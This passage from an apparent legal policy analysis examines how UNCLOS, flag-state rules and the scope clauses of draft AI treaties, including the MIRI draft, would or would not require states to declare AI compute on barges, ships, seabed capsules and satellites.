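A barge moored in a port is under the coastal state's authority, even if it has a foreign flag. A barge with no engine that stays at the same mooring in the EEZ for years is probably an installation, and so under the coastal state's authority too. The answer could be less certain for a converted ship that holds its position with thrusters, as some drilling ships do, because it has a ship's propulsion but operates like an installation. An operator who preferred the flag state's rules might also move the ship every few weeks to support a claim that it was still navigating.

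A platform that stands on the seabed is clearly an installation or structure. In the EEZ, Article 60 requires "due notice" of its construction and a permanent warning of its presence, and the coastal state can set up a safety zone of up to 500 meters around it. The notice is the nearest thing in UNCLOS to a facility declaration, but it is meant to prevent collisions. Other states would learn from it where the platform is, but not what computers are on it.

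A capsule on the seabed is also an installation, but UNCLOS treats cables as a separate category and lets every state lay them on another state's continental shelf. An operator would find it hard to argue that a capsule with hundreds of servers is just equipment attached to its cable, like the devices that amplify signals on long routes, because the capsule's main job is computing. The coastal state also has jurisdiction over cables used to operate installations under its authority, and can set conditions for any cable that enters its territorial sea. If the cable came ashore in a neighboring country, that country would also learn of the connection.

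Panthalassa's free-floating nodes are the hardest case. They have no mooring or cable, so they would always be ships under Hutchins's test. But UNCLOS requires a ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers, and a node has nobody on board. Its operators would work on land, possibly in a country other than the flag state. *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* argues that the flag state of an uncrewed ship must also exercise jurisdiction over the control center and its staff, and that the law of the sea may make this difficult. If an American company registered its nodes in Liberia and ran them from Oregon, Liberian inspectors would need US permission to visit the control room.

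A coastal state has the sovereign right to produce energy from waves in its EEZ, so even a node that counts as a ship would need that state's permission to stay there and generate power for its servers. The operator of a node crossing the EEZ could claim that it was only using the waves to travel, as a sailing ship uses the wind. UNCLOS sets no threshold for how much of the power can go to the servers before navigation becomes energy production.

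Hutchins concludes that every state may harvest ocean energy outside the EEZ, so the problem disappears there. FAI's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) points to the southern Pacific as a source of steady waves for Panthalassa, because winds there circle the globe without meeting land. Much of that water is hundreds of miles beyond any EEZ.

| Facility | Port or territorial sea | EEZ | High seas |
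|---|---|---|---|
| Moored barge | Coastal state | Probably coastal state | Flag state if still a ship |
| Fixed platform | Coastal state | Coastal state if commercial | Coastal state if on its shelf and commercial; otherwise unsettled |
| Cabled capsule | Coastal state | Coastal state if commercial | Coastal state if on its shelf and commercial; otherwise unsettled |
| Drifting node | Coastal state, unless passing through | Flag state if a ship; coastal state for energy production | Flag state if a ship; otherwise unsettled |

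### Does computing have an "economic purpose"?

Article 60 gives a coastal state exclusive rights over artificial islands in its EEZ. It covers other installations only if they are for the purposes in Article 56 or "other economic purposes", or if they "may interfere" with the coastal state's rights.

Selling computing is an economic purpose in the ordinary sense of the words, so the phrase "other economic purposes" in Article 60 probably covers a company that trains a model at sea and sells access to it on land. The company's lawyers could argue for a narrower reading, because Article 56 is about economic exploitation "of the zone" and servers take nothing from the zone except some space and cold water. The broader reading is more convincing because Article 60 already refers to the purposes in Article 56, and "other economic purposes" would add very little if it covered only the same things.

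A nonprofit laboratory that gave its model away could argue more convincingly that its purpose was not economic. The coastal state could still claim jurisdiction if the installation might interfere with the state's rights, for example because the installation's moorings obstructed fishing or its warm water harmed marine life. If waves or wind powered the servers, the state could rely on its right to that energy.

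These arguments depend on the facility being an installation. If it is a ship, the coastal state needs some other right. In two cases about tankers that had refueled fishing boats in a foreign EEZ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied the coastal state's powers closely to the text of the Convention on the Law of the Sea. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), it held that Guinea could apply its customs laws to installations in its EEZ but not throughout the zone. In *M/V Virginia G* (2014), it held that Guinea-Bissau could regulate the refueling of foreign fishing boats in its EEZ because this was connected to its rights over fish, but it did not extend that power to other refueling. A coastal state that wanted to inspect a foreign ship's AI chips would similarly have to connect the inspection to one of its rights listed in the convention, which do not include an interest in AI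 safety.

### A government's own computing

The answer can change if a foreign government runs the data center for its own use. Suppose state A's navy anchors a platform in state B's EEZ, trains a military model on it and sells nothing. That purpose is not obviously economic.

The gap in Article 60 is deliberate. During the negotiations, several delegations, particularly from Africa, proposed giving coastal states authority over all installations in the EEZ, including military ones, but their proposals failed. Oude Elferink attributes the limits mostly to maritime powers' interest in placing military devices in other states' EEZs. Some coastal states still consider such devices illegal in every case.

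State B could argue that the platform might interfere with its rights, and Oude Elferink notes that this wording leaves the coastal state some discretion. If the platform used wave power, B would have a stronger claim, because its rights over energy do not depend on who takes it or why. State A could invoke the freedom to use the sea in ways related to navigation. That argument might work for a device that helped A's submarines navigate, but it is much weaker for a platform that trains a model.

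If UNCLOS gave neither state the right, Article 59 would apply. It calls for resolving the conflict "on the basis of equity", considering how important the interests are to both states and to the international community. B could point to a widely supported AI treaty as evidence of what mattered to that community. But Article 59 only helps to settle a dispute after it has arisen, so the two governments could not use it to determine in advance which of them had to declare the platform.

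A could declare the platform even if B's authority over it were uncertain. A owns the platform and knows what is on it, so a treaty that covered a party's own facilities anywhere could require A to list it. Mixed use is more difficult. If the navy sold spare capacity to companies, or rented its servers from a company that owned the platform, B could argue that the installation had an economic purpose.

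A state can have legal authority over a facility without having access to it. China built a large artificial island at Mischief Reef, in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. An arbitral tribunal found in 2016 that China had no right to do so, and *Freedom of overflight* (Stewart, 2021) reaches the same conclusion. China rejected the ruling and kept the island. In 2018, a US Navy plane that flew near the reef received a radio message accusing it of violating Chinese sovereignty. If China installed AI servers there, the Philippines would have legal jurisdiction over the facility but no way to count the chips.

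### Flag states and the "genuine link"

Article 91 of UNCLOS lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 94 requires the state to exercise effective "jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters". The state must keep a register with the particulars of its ships, except very small ones, and make sure that qualified surveyors examine them from time to time. These surveys are about safety, and nothing in UNCLOS requires the surveyor to count AI chips, but a flag state could require its shipowners to report the number.

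UNCLOS does not define a genuine link. When Guinea arrested the *Saiga* in 1997, the ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was in Cyprus, its manager in Scotland and its charterer in Switzerland, and its crew was Ukrainian. Guinea argued that there was no genuine link and that it did not have to recognize the ship's nationality.

The tribunal disagreed. It held that the purpose of the genuine link is to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration. In *Virginia G*, which concerned a tanker flying Panama's flag, the tribunal added that the link is not a precondition for granting a ship nationality. The state's duty to exercise effective control begins once it has registered the ship.

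A foreign government therefore could not ignore a data center ship's flag just because the owner, engineers and customers were all in other countries. If it had clear grounds to believe that the flag state was not exercising proper control, it could report the facts, and Article 94 would require the flag state to investigate. The flag state would still decide what, if anything, to do about the ship.

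In both cases the tribunal also treated the ship as a unit. Bouyayachen explains in *Is the Captain a Code?* that this unit includes everything on board and everyone involved in operating the ship, whatever their nationality. By this reasoning, AI chips on a ship are linked to the flag state even if a foreign company owns them. But the tribunal used the idea to let flag states bring claims on behalf of foreign owners and crews, so it does not follow that a flag state has to know what each chip is doing.

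Bouyayachen would go further and include a ship's navigation data and software in the unit. She argues that if a flag state cannot monitor its ships' automated decisions, this should count as initial evidence that it is failing in its duties. She is concerned with tankers that broadcast false positions to evade sanctions. A flag state could accept her argument about steering and still deny that it had to supervise an AI model running on the same ship.

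A new treaty could give flag states that duty, but might not require them to prevent every violation. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing, the tribunal held that flag states have a duty of due diligence, which means they must take adequate measures and make their best efforts. If the same standard applied to AI chips, a state that demanded reports and checked them carefully might not be in breach if a shipowner deceived it.

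### Open registries and changes of flag

Countries with open registries accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions. In early 2024, three of them had nearly half of the world fleet by carrying capacity, according to UN Trade and Development. Liberia had about 17%, Panama about 16% and the Marshall Islands about 13%.

These registries vary in quality, and a large open registry can have a good record in safety inspections. Flag states commonly rely on classification societies to survey ships for them, and MarineLink reports that these societies are starting to write rules for floating data centers. If the rules required a list of the computing equipment, even a small registry could get the information it needs for a declaration.

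Registering a data center in a lenient country would be easier at sea than in orbit, because any state, even a landlocked one, can register a ship. The flag state is also not automatically liable, as a launching state is, so it has less reason to worry about what it registers.

Deep-sea mining already divides responsibility between states in this way. A mining company needs a state to sponsor its contract with the International Seabed Authority, but its ships can fly another state's flag. *Enforcement of Deep-Sea Mining Regulations at Sea* (Lily, Davis Mattis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company sponsored by Nauru whose ships were registered in Denmark and Malta. It warns that a flag state, which does not have to be a member of the Authority, could lawfully refuse to let the Authority's inspectors board. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have the same problem with a ship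 whose flag state had not joined.

Ships can also change flags. Article 92 prohibits a change during a voyage or a stay in port, unless the ship really has a new owner or moves to a new register. This exception is so broad that an owner could easily change flags once another registry agreed to take the ship. A data center ship could move from a treaty party's register to a non-party's without stopping its servers. The MIRI draft would require the old flag state to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, but a change of flag would not move them.

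### Ships without a nationality

An operator might try to avoid having a flag state. Under Article 92, a ship that uses two or more flags for convenience cannot claim any of those nationalities, and other states may treat it as stateless. They may do the same with a ship that no state has registered or that flies the flag of a country that does not exist.

Article 110 lets a warship stop and board a foreign ship on the high seas if there is reasonable ground to suspect that the ship has no nationality. The other grounds are piracy, the slave trade, illegal broadcasting in some cases, and a suspicion that the ship really has the warship's own nationality. Suspicion that a ship is hiding AI chips is not a ground. Officers first check the ship's documents and, if they are still suspicious, may examine the ship further. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it,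 the ship must be compensated for any loss.

Boarding would let a navy see that a ship was full of servers, but what the navy could do next is less certain. McDonough Monroy believes all states could enforce their laws on a stateless data center. The United States takes a similar view of stateless ships in drug cases. Other lawyers think Article 110 only allows a state to check the ship's nationality, and that the state needs some further connection before it can seize the ship or prosecute the crew. The owner's nationality or the origin of the chips might provide that connection.

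Either way, a registered ship is better protected than a stateless one, so an operator who wanted to keep inspectors away would do better to register with a state that had no interest in AI rules.

### Government ships

Article 95 gives warships on the high seas complete immunity from the jurisdiction of every state except their flag state. Article 96 does the same for other ships that a state owns or operates and uses "only on government non-commercial service". Both rules also apply in the EEZ. If a warship ignores a coastal state's laws on passage through its territorial sea, that state can order the ship to leave but cannot search it.

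A government could therefore put a secret AI cluster on a naval vessel and refuse all inspections. A large cluster would need a lot of power, but a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier might have enough for thousands of H100-equivalents. If the government had joined a treaty that covered its own ships, it would still have to declare the cluster, but the ship's immunity would prevent other parties from boarding to check unless the government had agreed to this in the treaty.

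Immunity is narrower for ships that are not warships. A state-owned ship that sold computing to private customers would lose the protection of Article 96, because its service would no longer be solely non-commercial. A foreign navy would struggle to prove these sales from outside the ship, since customers could connect by satellite.

Neither article mentions installations, so a state that owned a platform could not rely on them to claim immunity for it. The state would probably rely instead on the general rules that protect state property from foreign courts.

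### Installations on the high seas

Article 87 gives every state the freedom to build installations "permitted under international law" on the high seas, with due regard for other states' interests. It does not assign jurisdiction over the finished installations or require anyone to register them.

Hutchins calls the lack of rules for energy projects on the high seas a "gaping hole". He also suggests that the rules for EEZ installations apply there with the necessary changes, but Article 80, which contains that phrase, extends them only to the continental shelf. Oude Elferink is more cautious and thinks the EEZ rules, along with those for deep-seabed mining installations, are a reasonable starting point for working out what "due regard" requires. That could mean giving notice and marking the site, but it would not identify the state that had to declare the computers.

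McDonough Monroy infers from the rules on pollution that the state that deploys an installation on the high seas has jurisdiction over it. The articles he cites deal with seabed activities and installations under a coastal state's jurisdiction, so they only weakly support his claim about the high seas. Lily and colleagues infer from other articles that a state can register an installation, but they acknowledge that UNCLOS does not clearly say so. They also point out that an installation might have a flag state while traveling to a site and lose it when the registration ends.

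Suppose a company towed an unregistered platform into the middle of the Pacific and anchored it there. If the platform was a ship, it would be stateless and a warship could board it under Article 110. If it was an installation, that article would not clearly apply, because it refers to ships. The company's home state could still regulate the company as its national and order it to report its chips. But no state would have undisputed authority over the platform itself, so an AI treaty that relied on such authority might leave the platform undeclared.

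This gap is mostly theoretical for now, because anchoring in the deep ocean is expensive and the only company that clearly aims to work there plans to use moving nodes. The gap could matter for those nodes if states decided that a device with no crew, propeller or destination was not a ship.

### Could a floating cluster be its own state?

Del Complex, the artist's project behind BlueSea, claimed that each of its barges could become a sovereign state. BlueSea is fictional, but the claim relied on real treaties, UNCLOS and the Montevideo Convention of 1933, and a serious company could make the same argument. The Montevideo Convention's criteria for statehood are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

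According to OODA Loop, the security staff were supposed to be the population. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* describes them as a private force that would defend the barge against "kinetic threats". Guards employed on a barge, with homes and passports elsewhere, are hard to see as a nation's permanent population.

Territory is an even greater obstacle. A drifting barge has no fixed location, and Article 89 of UNCLOS prevents any state from claiming the water around it. Under UNCLOS, artificial islands and installations also lack the status of islands, so they have no territorial sea. *Flying Too Low* notes that it is unsettled whether an artificial island can be territory in a wider legal sense. That uncertainty concerns large, permanent structures that existing states have built, such as China's in the South China Sea, and offers little help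 to a company with a barge. In 1978 a German court rejected the claim that Sealand was a state, partly because a man-made platform was not a natural part of the Earth's surface.

A company could appoint a government but could not make other governments deal with the one it appointed. McDonough Monroy accepts that general international law, not UNCLOS, determines whether a new state exists. He argues that states are very reluctant to recognize claims on the high seas because those waters are open to all states.

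If a barge somehow became a state, it would start outside every AI treaty and have no duty to declare anything. If its claim to statehood failed, the operator would be worse off than an ordinary shipowner, because a barge flying only its own invented flag would be a stateless ship, which any navy could board. McDonough Monroy suggests that Del Complex would do better to register its barges in a country sympathetic to its aims. Other states would at least have to respect that country's flag.

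## How the wording of an AI treaty would count or miss these facilities

The United States supervises SpaceX and will have jurisdiction over any Starmind satellites on its register, but neither requires it to tell other governments how many AI chips are in orbit. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for its companies' compliance with that treaty, which does not mention computing. The law of the sea does not require a flag state to report chips either. The AI treaty itself would have to create a duty to declare them, and its scope clause would determine which places, things and people that duty covers.

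If an AI treaty had no scope clause, a government that preferred not to declare its satellites could claim that the treaty did not cover them. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless the parties intended something else. The article does not settle whether the treaty also applies outside that territory.

### Four ways to word the scope

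A duty to declare data centers "within its territory" covers a state's land, ports and territorial sea. A foreign ship counts while it is in port, and a satellite counts until it leaves the launch site. The wording is clear, but it misses data centers in orbit or more than 12 nautical miles offshore.

"Under its jurisdiction" also covers ships that fly the state's flag, satellites on its register and most commercial installations in its EEZ. The phrase fits existing law well, because the Outer Space Treaty and UNCLOS both use "jurisdiction and control" for a state's authority over its satellites and ships. The phrase is less clear when a company runs a data center abroad. Richardson and colleagues describe an operator's nationality as a "hook" that its home state can use to reach a foreign data center. A government that wanted to avoid declaring the data center could argue that it had jurisdiction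 over the company but not over the facility.

If the treaty covers facilities "under its jurisdiction or control", a state has to declare a facility when it has either jurisdiction or control over it. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this wording for inspections, which can take place on a party's territory or in "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that party. If control means that the government itself controls the place, the words "or control" mainly add state-run facilities, such as a naval platform in another country's EEZ. If control includes the power to make a company switch off its machines, they add the operator's home state in almost every case.

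The broadest of the four formulas comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state accepts them for any civilian nuclear work "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The last part refers to activities instead of places, which matters for a firm that rents chips on a satellite it does not control. The word "anywhere" rules out the argument that orbit or the high seas is too remote to count.

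A broader formula covers more facilities but can make several states responsible for the same one, and none of the four formulas sets an order of priority among those states.

### The MIRI draft, article by article

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 has no single scope clause. Its articles use different words:

| Article | Subject | Scope wording | Result at sea and in orbit |
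|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ban on developing superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" | Covers a party's ships and satellites |
| IV | Limits on training | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | Follows the company, wherever its chips are |
| V | Declaring chip clusters | "within their jurisdiction" | Covers a party's ships and satellites; unclear for its companies' facilities elsewhere |
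| VI | Chip sales | "entities outside a Party State" | Depends on where the buyer is, not where the chips go |
| X | Challenge inspections | "the nation in which the site is present" | No such nation in orbit or on the high seas |
| XII | Military and other protective actions | "anywhere on earth" | Read literally, leaves out orbit |
| XV | Withdrawal from the agreement | "from its territory" | Does not require removal of chips at sea or in orbit |

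Some of these differences are probably accidental. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) shortens the wording of Article I to "within their jurisdiction", which suggests that "borders" was not meant to add anything. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same words in Article V. It describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law", and they expected governments to rewrite the text. But a government that signed the text unchanged could choose the reading that suited it, because "jurisdiction", "facility" and "location" are not among the 20 terms defined in Article II.

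Article V requires parties to ensure that all covered chip clusters within their jurisdiction are in declared facilities, and then to submit a register of "their" clusters. If an American company runs a drifting node registered in Liberia, Liberia would have to declare it because it has jurisdiction as the flag state. The United States would have to declare the node only if "within their jurisdiction" also covered what American companies own abroad.

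The rule on training is wider than the rule on declaring chips. Article IV requires a party to report any training run above 10²² calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) by any entity within its jurisdiction. If the American company planned such a run on its Liberian node, the United States would have to report the run in advance, even if it did not have to declare the chips. That report could reveal a data center that Liberia had left off its register.

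Article V requires that declared facilities be "accessible to physical inspection". It gives the example of inspectors being able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A boat traveling at 15 knots covers 180 nautical miles in that time, so many sites in an EEZ would qualify, but a node in the middle of the Pacific might not. Declaring a satellite would not be enough to satisfy Article V, because nobody could inspect it in person in orbit. Article IV also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at the training facility before they approve a run above 10²² FLOP.

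On a plain reading, this rule would bar a party from keeping a covered cluster in orbit, even if it declared every chip. Drafters would have to loosen the rule if they only wanted to know about orbital data centers, and would probably prefer an explicit ban if they wanted to prohibit them.

Article VI could catch some facilities before they leave land. It requires monitoring of all new AI chips from the factory "until they are installed in declared" clusters, regardless of jurisdiction. A company that put new chips on an undeclared satellite would break that chain of monitoring. The rule does not cover chips made before the agreement. The restrictions on sales are also limited because they concern the buyer rather than the chips' destination. A sale to a company in Oregon would have a presumption of approval even if the company planned to send the chips to the high seas.

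Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their inspection clause is narrower. They quote the Convention's reference to places under a party's jurisdiction or control, while their own text requires the nation where the site is present to grant access within 24 hours. A flag state could point out that a ship on the high seas is not present in any nation.

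The withdrawal clause has a similar weakness. A state that leaves the agreement must remove all covered clusters from its territory or permanently disable them, but its satellites are not on its territory. Other parties could still rely on a broader sentence in the same article, which requires the departing state to help them ensure that it cannot train dangerous systems afterwards.

Scher and colleagues considered cross-border activities in their restrictions on AI research, giving the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The version on the book's website separately forbids funding, hosting and supervising banned research, and providing chips for it, so each state involved would be responsible for its own part. Article V does not divide the duty to declare in this way.

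### A draft without a scope clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each party would "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware". This wording does not specify whose hardware a party would have to report, where the hardware has to be, or how much counts as large.

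A broad reading of this might require a party to report a cluster it knew of on a foreign ship, because the text does not limit the duty to a party's own facilities. But "self-report" suggests that each state reports only what belongs to it in some sense, and a reluctant government would argue that this meant facilities on its territory. The rest of the draft lends that argument some support, because parties agree to negotiate a protocol that lets independent evaluators investigate "within their borders", which would not include a satellite or a ship on the high seas.

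Another article of Miotti's draft makes each party responsible for regulating AI developers under its jurisdiction. It would cover an American developer that trained a model in orbit, but the United States could comply by imposing safety rules on the developer without declaring where the chips were.

### The dispute over floating nuclear power plants

Nuclear lawyers have already had to apply the safeguards formula to one kind of large floating industrial facility, the nuclear power plant built on a barge or similar hull. Such a plant can supply a remote town, and some companies want to use them to power offshore oil and gas fields. Russia operates one, the *Akademik Lomonosov*, at the Arctic port of Pevek. That plant is in Russian waters, so Russia is responsible for it on the basis of territory. The dispute is over who is responsible for plants that might operate for years in another country's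 EEZ.

If a floating nuclear plant under the Russian flag supplied an oil field in the exclusive economic zone of a country without nuclear weapons, the coastal state could claim jurisdiction over it as an installation, and Russia could claim jurisdiction as the flag state. If a Russian state company ran the reactor, Russia might also have control. The safeguards formula treats jurisdiction and control as alternatives, and the IAEA has not said which takes priority.

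The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA would therefore have a right to inspect the plant's reactor if the coastal state's obligations applied, but might not if only Russia's did.

At an IAEA symposium in November 2023, a lawyer from the agency said that a state must inform it if the state operates such a plant in its territorial waters or in the contiguous zone just beyond them. For the EEZ, the lawyer said it was "for the State to decide", taking UNCLOS into account. If an AI treaty left the same choice to its parties, a coastal state could decline to declare a barge in its EEZ without clearly breaking the treaty.

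The disagreement is partly about what kind of object the plant is. Russian law treats it as a ship, so it is listed in the Russian shipping register and needs maritime certificates as well as a nuclear license. But the main convention on safety at sea mostly applies to ships with mechanical propulsion, which a towed barge does not have. During delivery, the plant might count as cargo. A 2013 IAEA study of transportable plants covered their passage through different waters but not long-term operation in a foreign EEZ.

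Some lawyers argue that a floating nuclear plant becomes an installation once it is fixed in place, whatever flag it flies. The coastal state would then include it in its own safeguards agreement and apply its own security rules. The flag state would remain responsible while the plant was moving. Supporters compare the plants to oil rigs and cite an IAEA expert group on liability for nuclear accidents, which considers a plant in a fixed position to be a nuclear installation.

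The argument is convincing for a plant that powers an oil field, because such a plant stays in one place and has an obvious economic purpose. The liability group's opinion is weaker support, since a rule on who pays for an accident does not determine who reports to inspectors. The comparison with oil rigs is also disputable, because lawyers have described deepwater rigs as vessels under their flag state's jurisdiction even in a foreign EEZ. The two governments could settle the question in a bilateral agreement, but they could also use one to exempt the plant from the stricter obligations.

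Most of this reasoning also applies to an AI barge moored in an EEZ, but not to a free-floating data center, which would remain the flag state's responsibility because it is never fixed in place.

### Five test cases

The four formulas can be compared by applying them to five facilities, on the assumption that every state involved has joined the treaty:

- A company in state A operates a satellite launched from state B and registered in state C. A firm in state D leases its chips.
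- A Canadian company moors a Liberian-flagged barge in Chile's EEZ and sells computing from it.
- A Chinese company runs a capsule in China's territorial sea, with a cable to the Chinese coast.
- An American company runs a Liberian-registered node that drifts on the high seas.
- An American company sells a US-registered satellite in orbit to a company in Kenya, which had no part in the launch.

The table shows how many states would have to declare each facility. In the "jurisdiction" column, a state counts only if it has jurisdiction over the facility itself. In the last two columns, "control" includes a state's power to give orders to the company that operates the facility.

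| Facility | Within its territory | Under its jurisdiction | Under its jurisdiction or control | Safeguards formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite with leased chips | None | One: C | Several: A and C | Several: A, C and perhaps D |
| Foreign-flagged barge in an EEZ | None | One, but disputed: Chile or Liberia | Several: Canada, and Chile or Liberia | Several: Canada, and Chile or Liberia |
| Cabled capsule in the territorial sea | One: China | One: China | One: China | One: China |
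| Drifting node on the high seas | None | One: Liberia | Several: Liberia and the US | Several: Liberia and the US |
| Satellite sold in orbit | None | One: the US | Several: Kenya and the US | Several: Kenya and the US |

A treaty that covered only facilities in a state's territory would miss four of the five, all except the underwater capsule, which China would have to declare under every formula. Teague and colleagues examine underwater data centers as a way for states to avoid declaring computing. Ordinary treaty wording would already cover capsules close to shore, so the risk there is that a state would conceal them.

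Two entries in the "jurisdiction" column are uncertain. Chile and Liberia could each classify the barge in a way that makes it the other's responsibility, and an unregistered node might not be clearly under any state's jurisdiction. The wider formulas would still apply to Canada and the United States in these cases, through the companies.

Under the "jurisdiction" formula, the United States would have to declare the satellite sold in orbit because it remains the state of registry. It would probably know less about the satellite than Kenya, where the owner and its records now are. The MIRI draft would at least alert other parties to the sale, because Article VI forbids any party to sell AI chips without authorization. The sale would probably go ahead if Kenya were a party to the treaty, but would normally be refused if it were not.

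A lease is easier to miss because the chips do not change owner. Scher and colleagues accept that customers in non-party states could rent chips remotely from party states, because monitors at the data center would see how the customers used the chips. That safeguard works only if someone has declared the satellite and found a way to monitor it.

If "control" meant only a government's own control, the operators' home states would drop out of the last two columns, because all five facilities belong to private companies. The results would then be much the same as in the "jurisdiction" column. To cover those home states, the treaty would need to define "control" to include control by a party's private companies, or define "jurisdiction" to include a party's companies abroad.

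It is a smaller problem for several states to declare the same satellite than for none to declare it. The MIRI register includes serial numbers, so the technical body could match duplicate entries and count the chips once. If only one state declared a satellite that two should have, the missing entry could also be useful, because it would show that the other government either did not know about the satellite or had chosen not to report it.

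### Why the threshold is 16 chips

Even if the scope clause covers a facility, a state has to declare it only if it has enough computing power. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents and defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Operations on shorter numbers count for proportionally less.

Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that individuals would not cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also wanted a cluster just below the limit to be too slow for serious violations. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

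A satellite reaches this limit with about 24 kW for its computers, or perhaps 8 kW with the newest chips. A 100 kW satellite would carry about 67 H100-equivalents, or 200 with newer chips, and scaling up the estimate for 16 H100s gives these times:

| H100-equivalents on one satellite | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 67 | 1.7 days | About 6 months |
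| 200 | 14 hours | About 2 months |

One large satellite could therefore complete a banned training run well within its five-year life, without exchanging data with other satellites. Slow links make it hard to train the largest models in orbit, but 10²⁴ FLOP is far below that scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute.

Scher and colleagues expect that the limit might also have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, which would halve the power needed to reach it. They acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

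### Is a constellation one facility or thousands?

In the glossary of Baker and colleagues, a server contains AI chips, a cluster is a set of connected servers, and a data center is a facility that hosts clusters. These units fit inside one another on land, but in orbit a cluster may consist of many satellites with no building around them. If a treaty required states to declare "data centers", the term could refer to each satellite or to the whole constellation.

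The MIRI draft counts clusters. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are physically co-located, if they are networked to perform work together, or if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second. Starlink's laser links carry about 100 gigabits per second, so one such link between two satellites would be enough. Under this definition, all of Starmind would be one cluster, which could also include any data center on the ground with a fast enough connection to it.

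Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because ordinary internet connections are slower. The test is good at catching people who link several small groups of chips, but it does not show where a very large network ends.

Whether connected satellites count as one cluster makes little difference when each satellite is large, because the register has to list every chip in a cluster. It matters more when each satellite is small. The 12 satellites of China's Three-Body constellation have perhaps two or three H100-equivalents between them, so they would be exempt even as one cluster. If China launched more of the same kind and connected them, the constellation would pass the limit at roughly 80 satellites, even though each carries only a fraction of an H100-equivalent.

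The unit also matters when a constellation has more than one state of registry. Suppose three states each register satellites with a total of 10 H100-equivalents, and lasers link all the satellites. The combined total of 30 is above the limit, but no state has jurisdiction over more than 10. Each state could claim that it had no covered cluster within its jurisdiction. The draft does not specify whether a state must declare its part of a cluster when the rest is under other states' jurisdiction.

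Article V also forbids parties from spreading their chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible. A million satellites would presumably break that rule if each counted as a location. If the whole constellation counted as one location, the United States could claim to comply, even though inspectors would have just as much to check.

An operator might try to stay below the limit by putting 15 H100-equivalents on each satellite and leaving out the laser links between them. A thousand of these satellites would have 15,000 H100-equivalents in total, and each could answer users' questions on its own. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid a declaration, but the operator could argue that the satellites were never a cluster.

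That claim would be hard to sustain if the satellites shared a rocket. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a satellite of this size would weigh about 0.9 tonnes, so Starship could carry around 165 of them, totaling about 2,500 H100-equivalents. Before launch, they would all sit in one payload bay and would surely count as physically co-located. The state that hosted the launch would have a covered cluster on its territory, and releasing the satellites separately would look like the splitting that the draft forbids.

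Under the same test, seabed capsules that lie together and share a cable to shore would probably count as co-located. The 100 capsules that Highlander plans off Hainan would then be far above the limit as a single site, though some might be exempt if they were counted separately.

### The location of something that moves

In the MIRI draft, a cluster's location helps determine which party has jurisdiction, which nation has to admit inspectors and whether they can get there in 12 hours. All three change when a ship carrying a cluster moves, but a party has to update its register only every 90 days.

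If Chile and Liberia agree that the Liberian barge in Chile's EEZ is an installation while moored there, Chile declares it. If a tug tows the barge to the high seas a week later, it is a Liberian ship there. Chile does not have to correct its register until its next update, and Liberia might not have to add the barge until its own. At 5 knots, a tow could cover 10,800 nautical miles in 90 days, half the distance around the world.

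The draft's rule on transfers might prevent this. Parties must give 14 days' notice of any "planned transfer of AI chips", and the technical body must approve the transfer. Taking the barge out of Chile's EEZ could count as a transfer. However, the rule also refers to custody and receipt, which suggests it covers chips that move from one facility or owner to another. The barge's owner could argue that the chips never left their declared facility, because the facility moved with them.

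Neither reading works for every facility that moves. If every change of position were a transfer, a ship would need approval for each voyage, and a satellite that circles the Earth about 1,400 times in 90 days could never comply. A barge could pass from one state's jurisdiction to another's without notice if movement never counted. The rule fits better when a satellite is launched or a new node is towed out of port, because the chips are leaving a place on land where inspectors could watch.

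The closest thing a satellite has to an address is its orbit. Other governments could use the orbit to identify the declared satellite, but not to place it in a country, because it isn't in one. For a drifting node, a party could give an operating area, but the area would have to be small enough for someone to find the node.

The draft also has no easy way to take a satellite off the register. Under Article V, broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and parties may not destroy chips without oversight. A constellation of a million satellites would need about 200,000 certificates a year, for hardware that had mostly burned up in the atmosphere. The dead satellites that SpaceX wants to leave in space would stay on the register indefinitely, unless the technical body accepted some other proof that their chips no longer worked.

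## States that are not parties, and other ways to reach a facility

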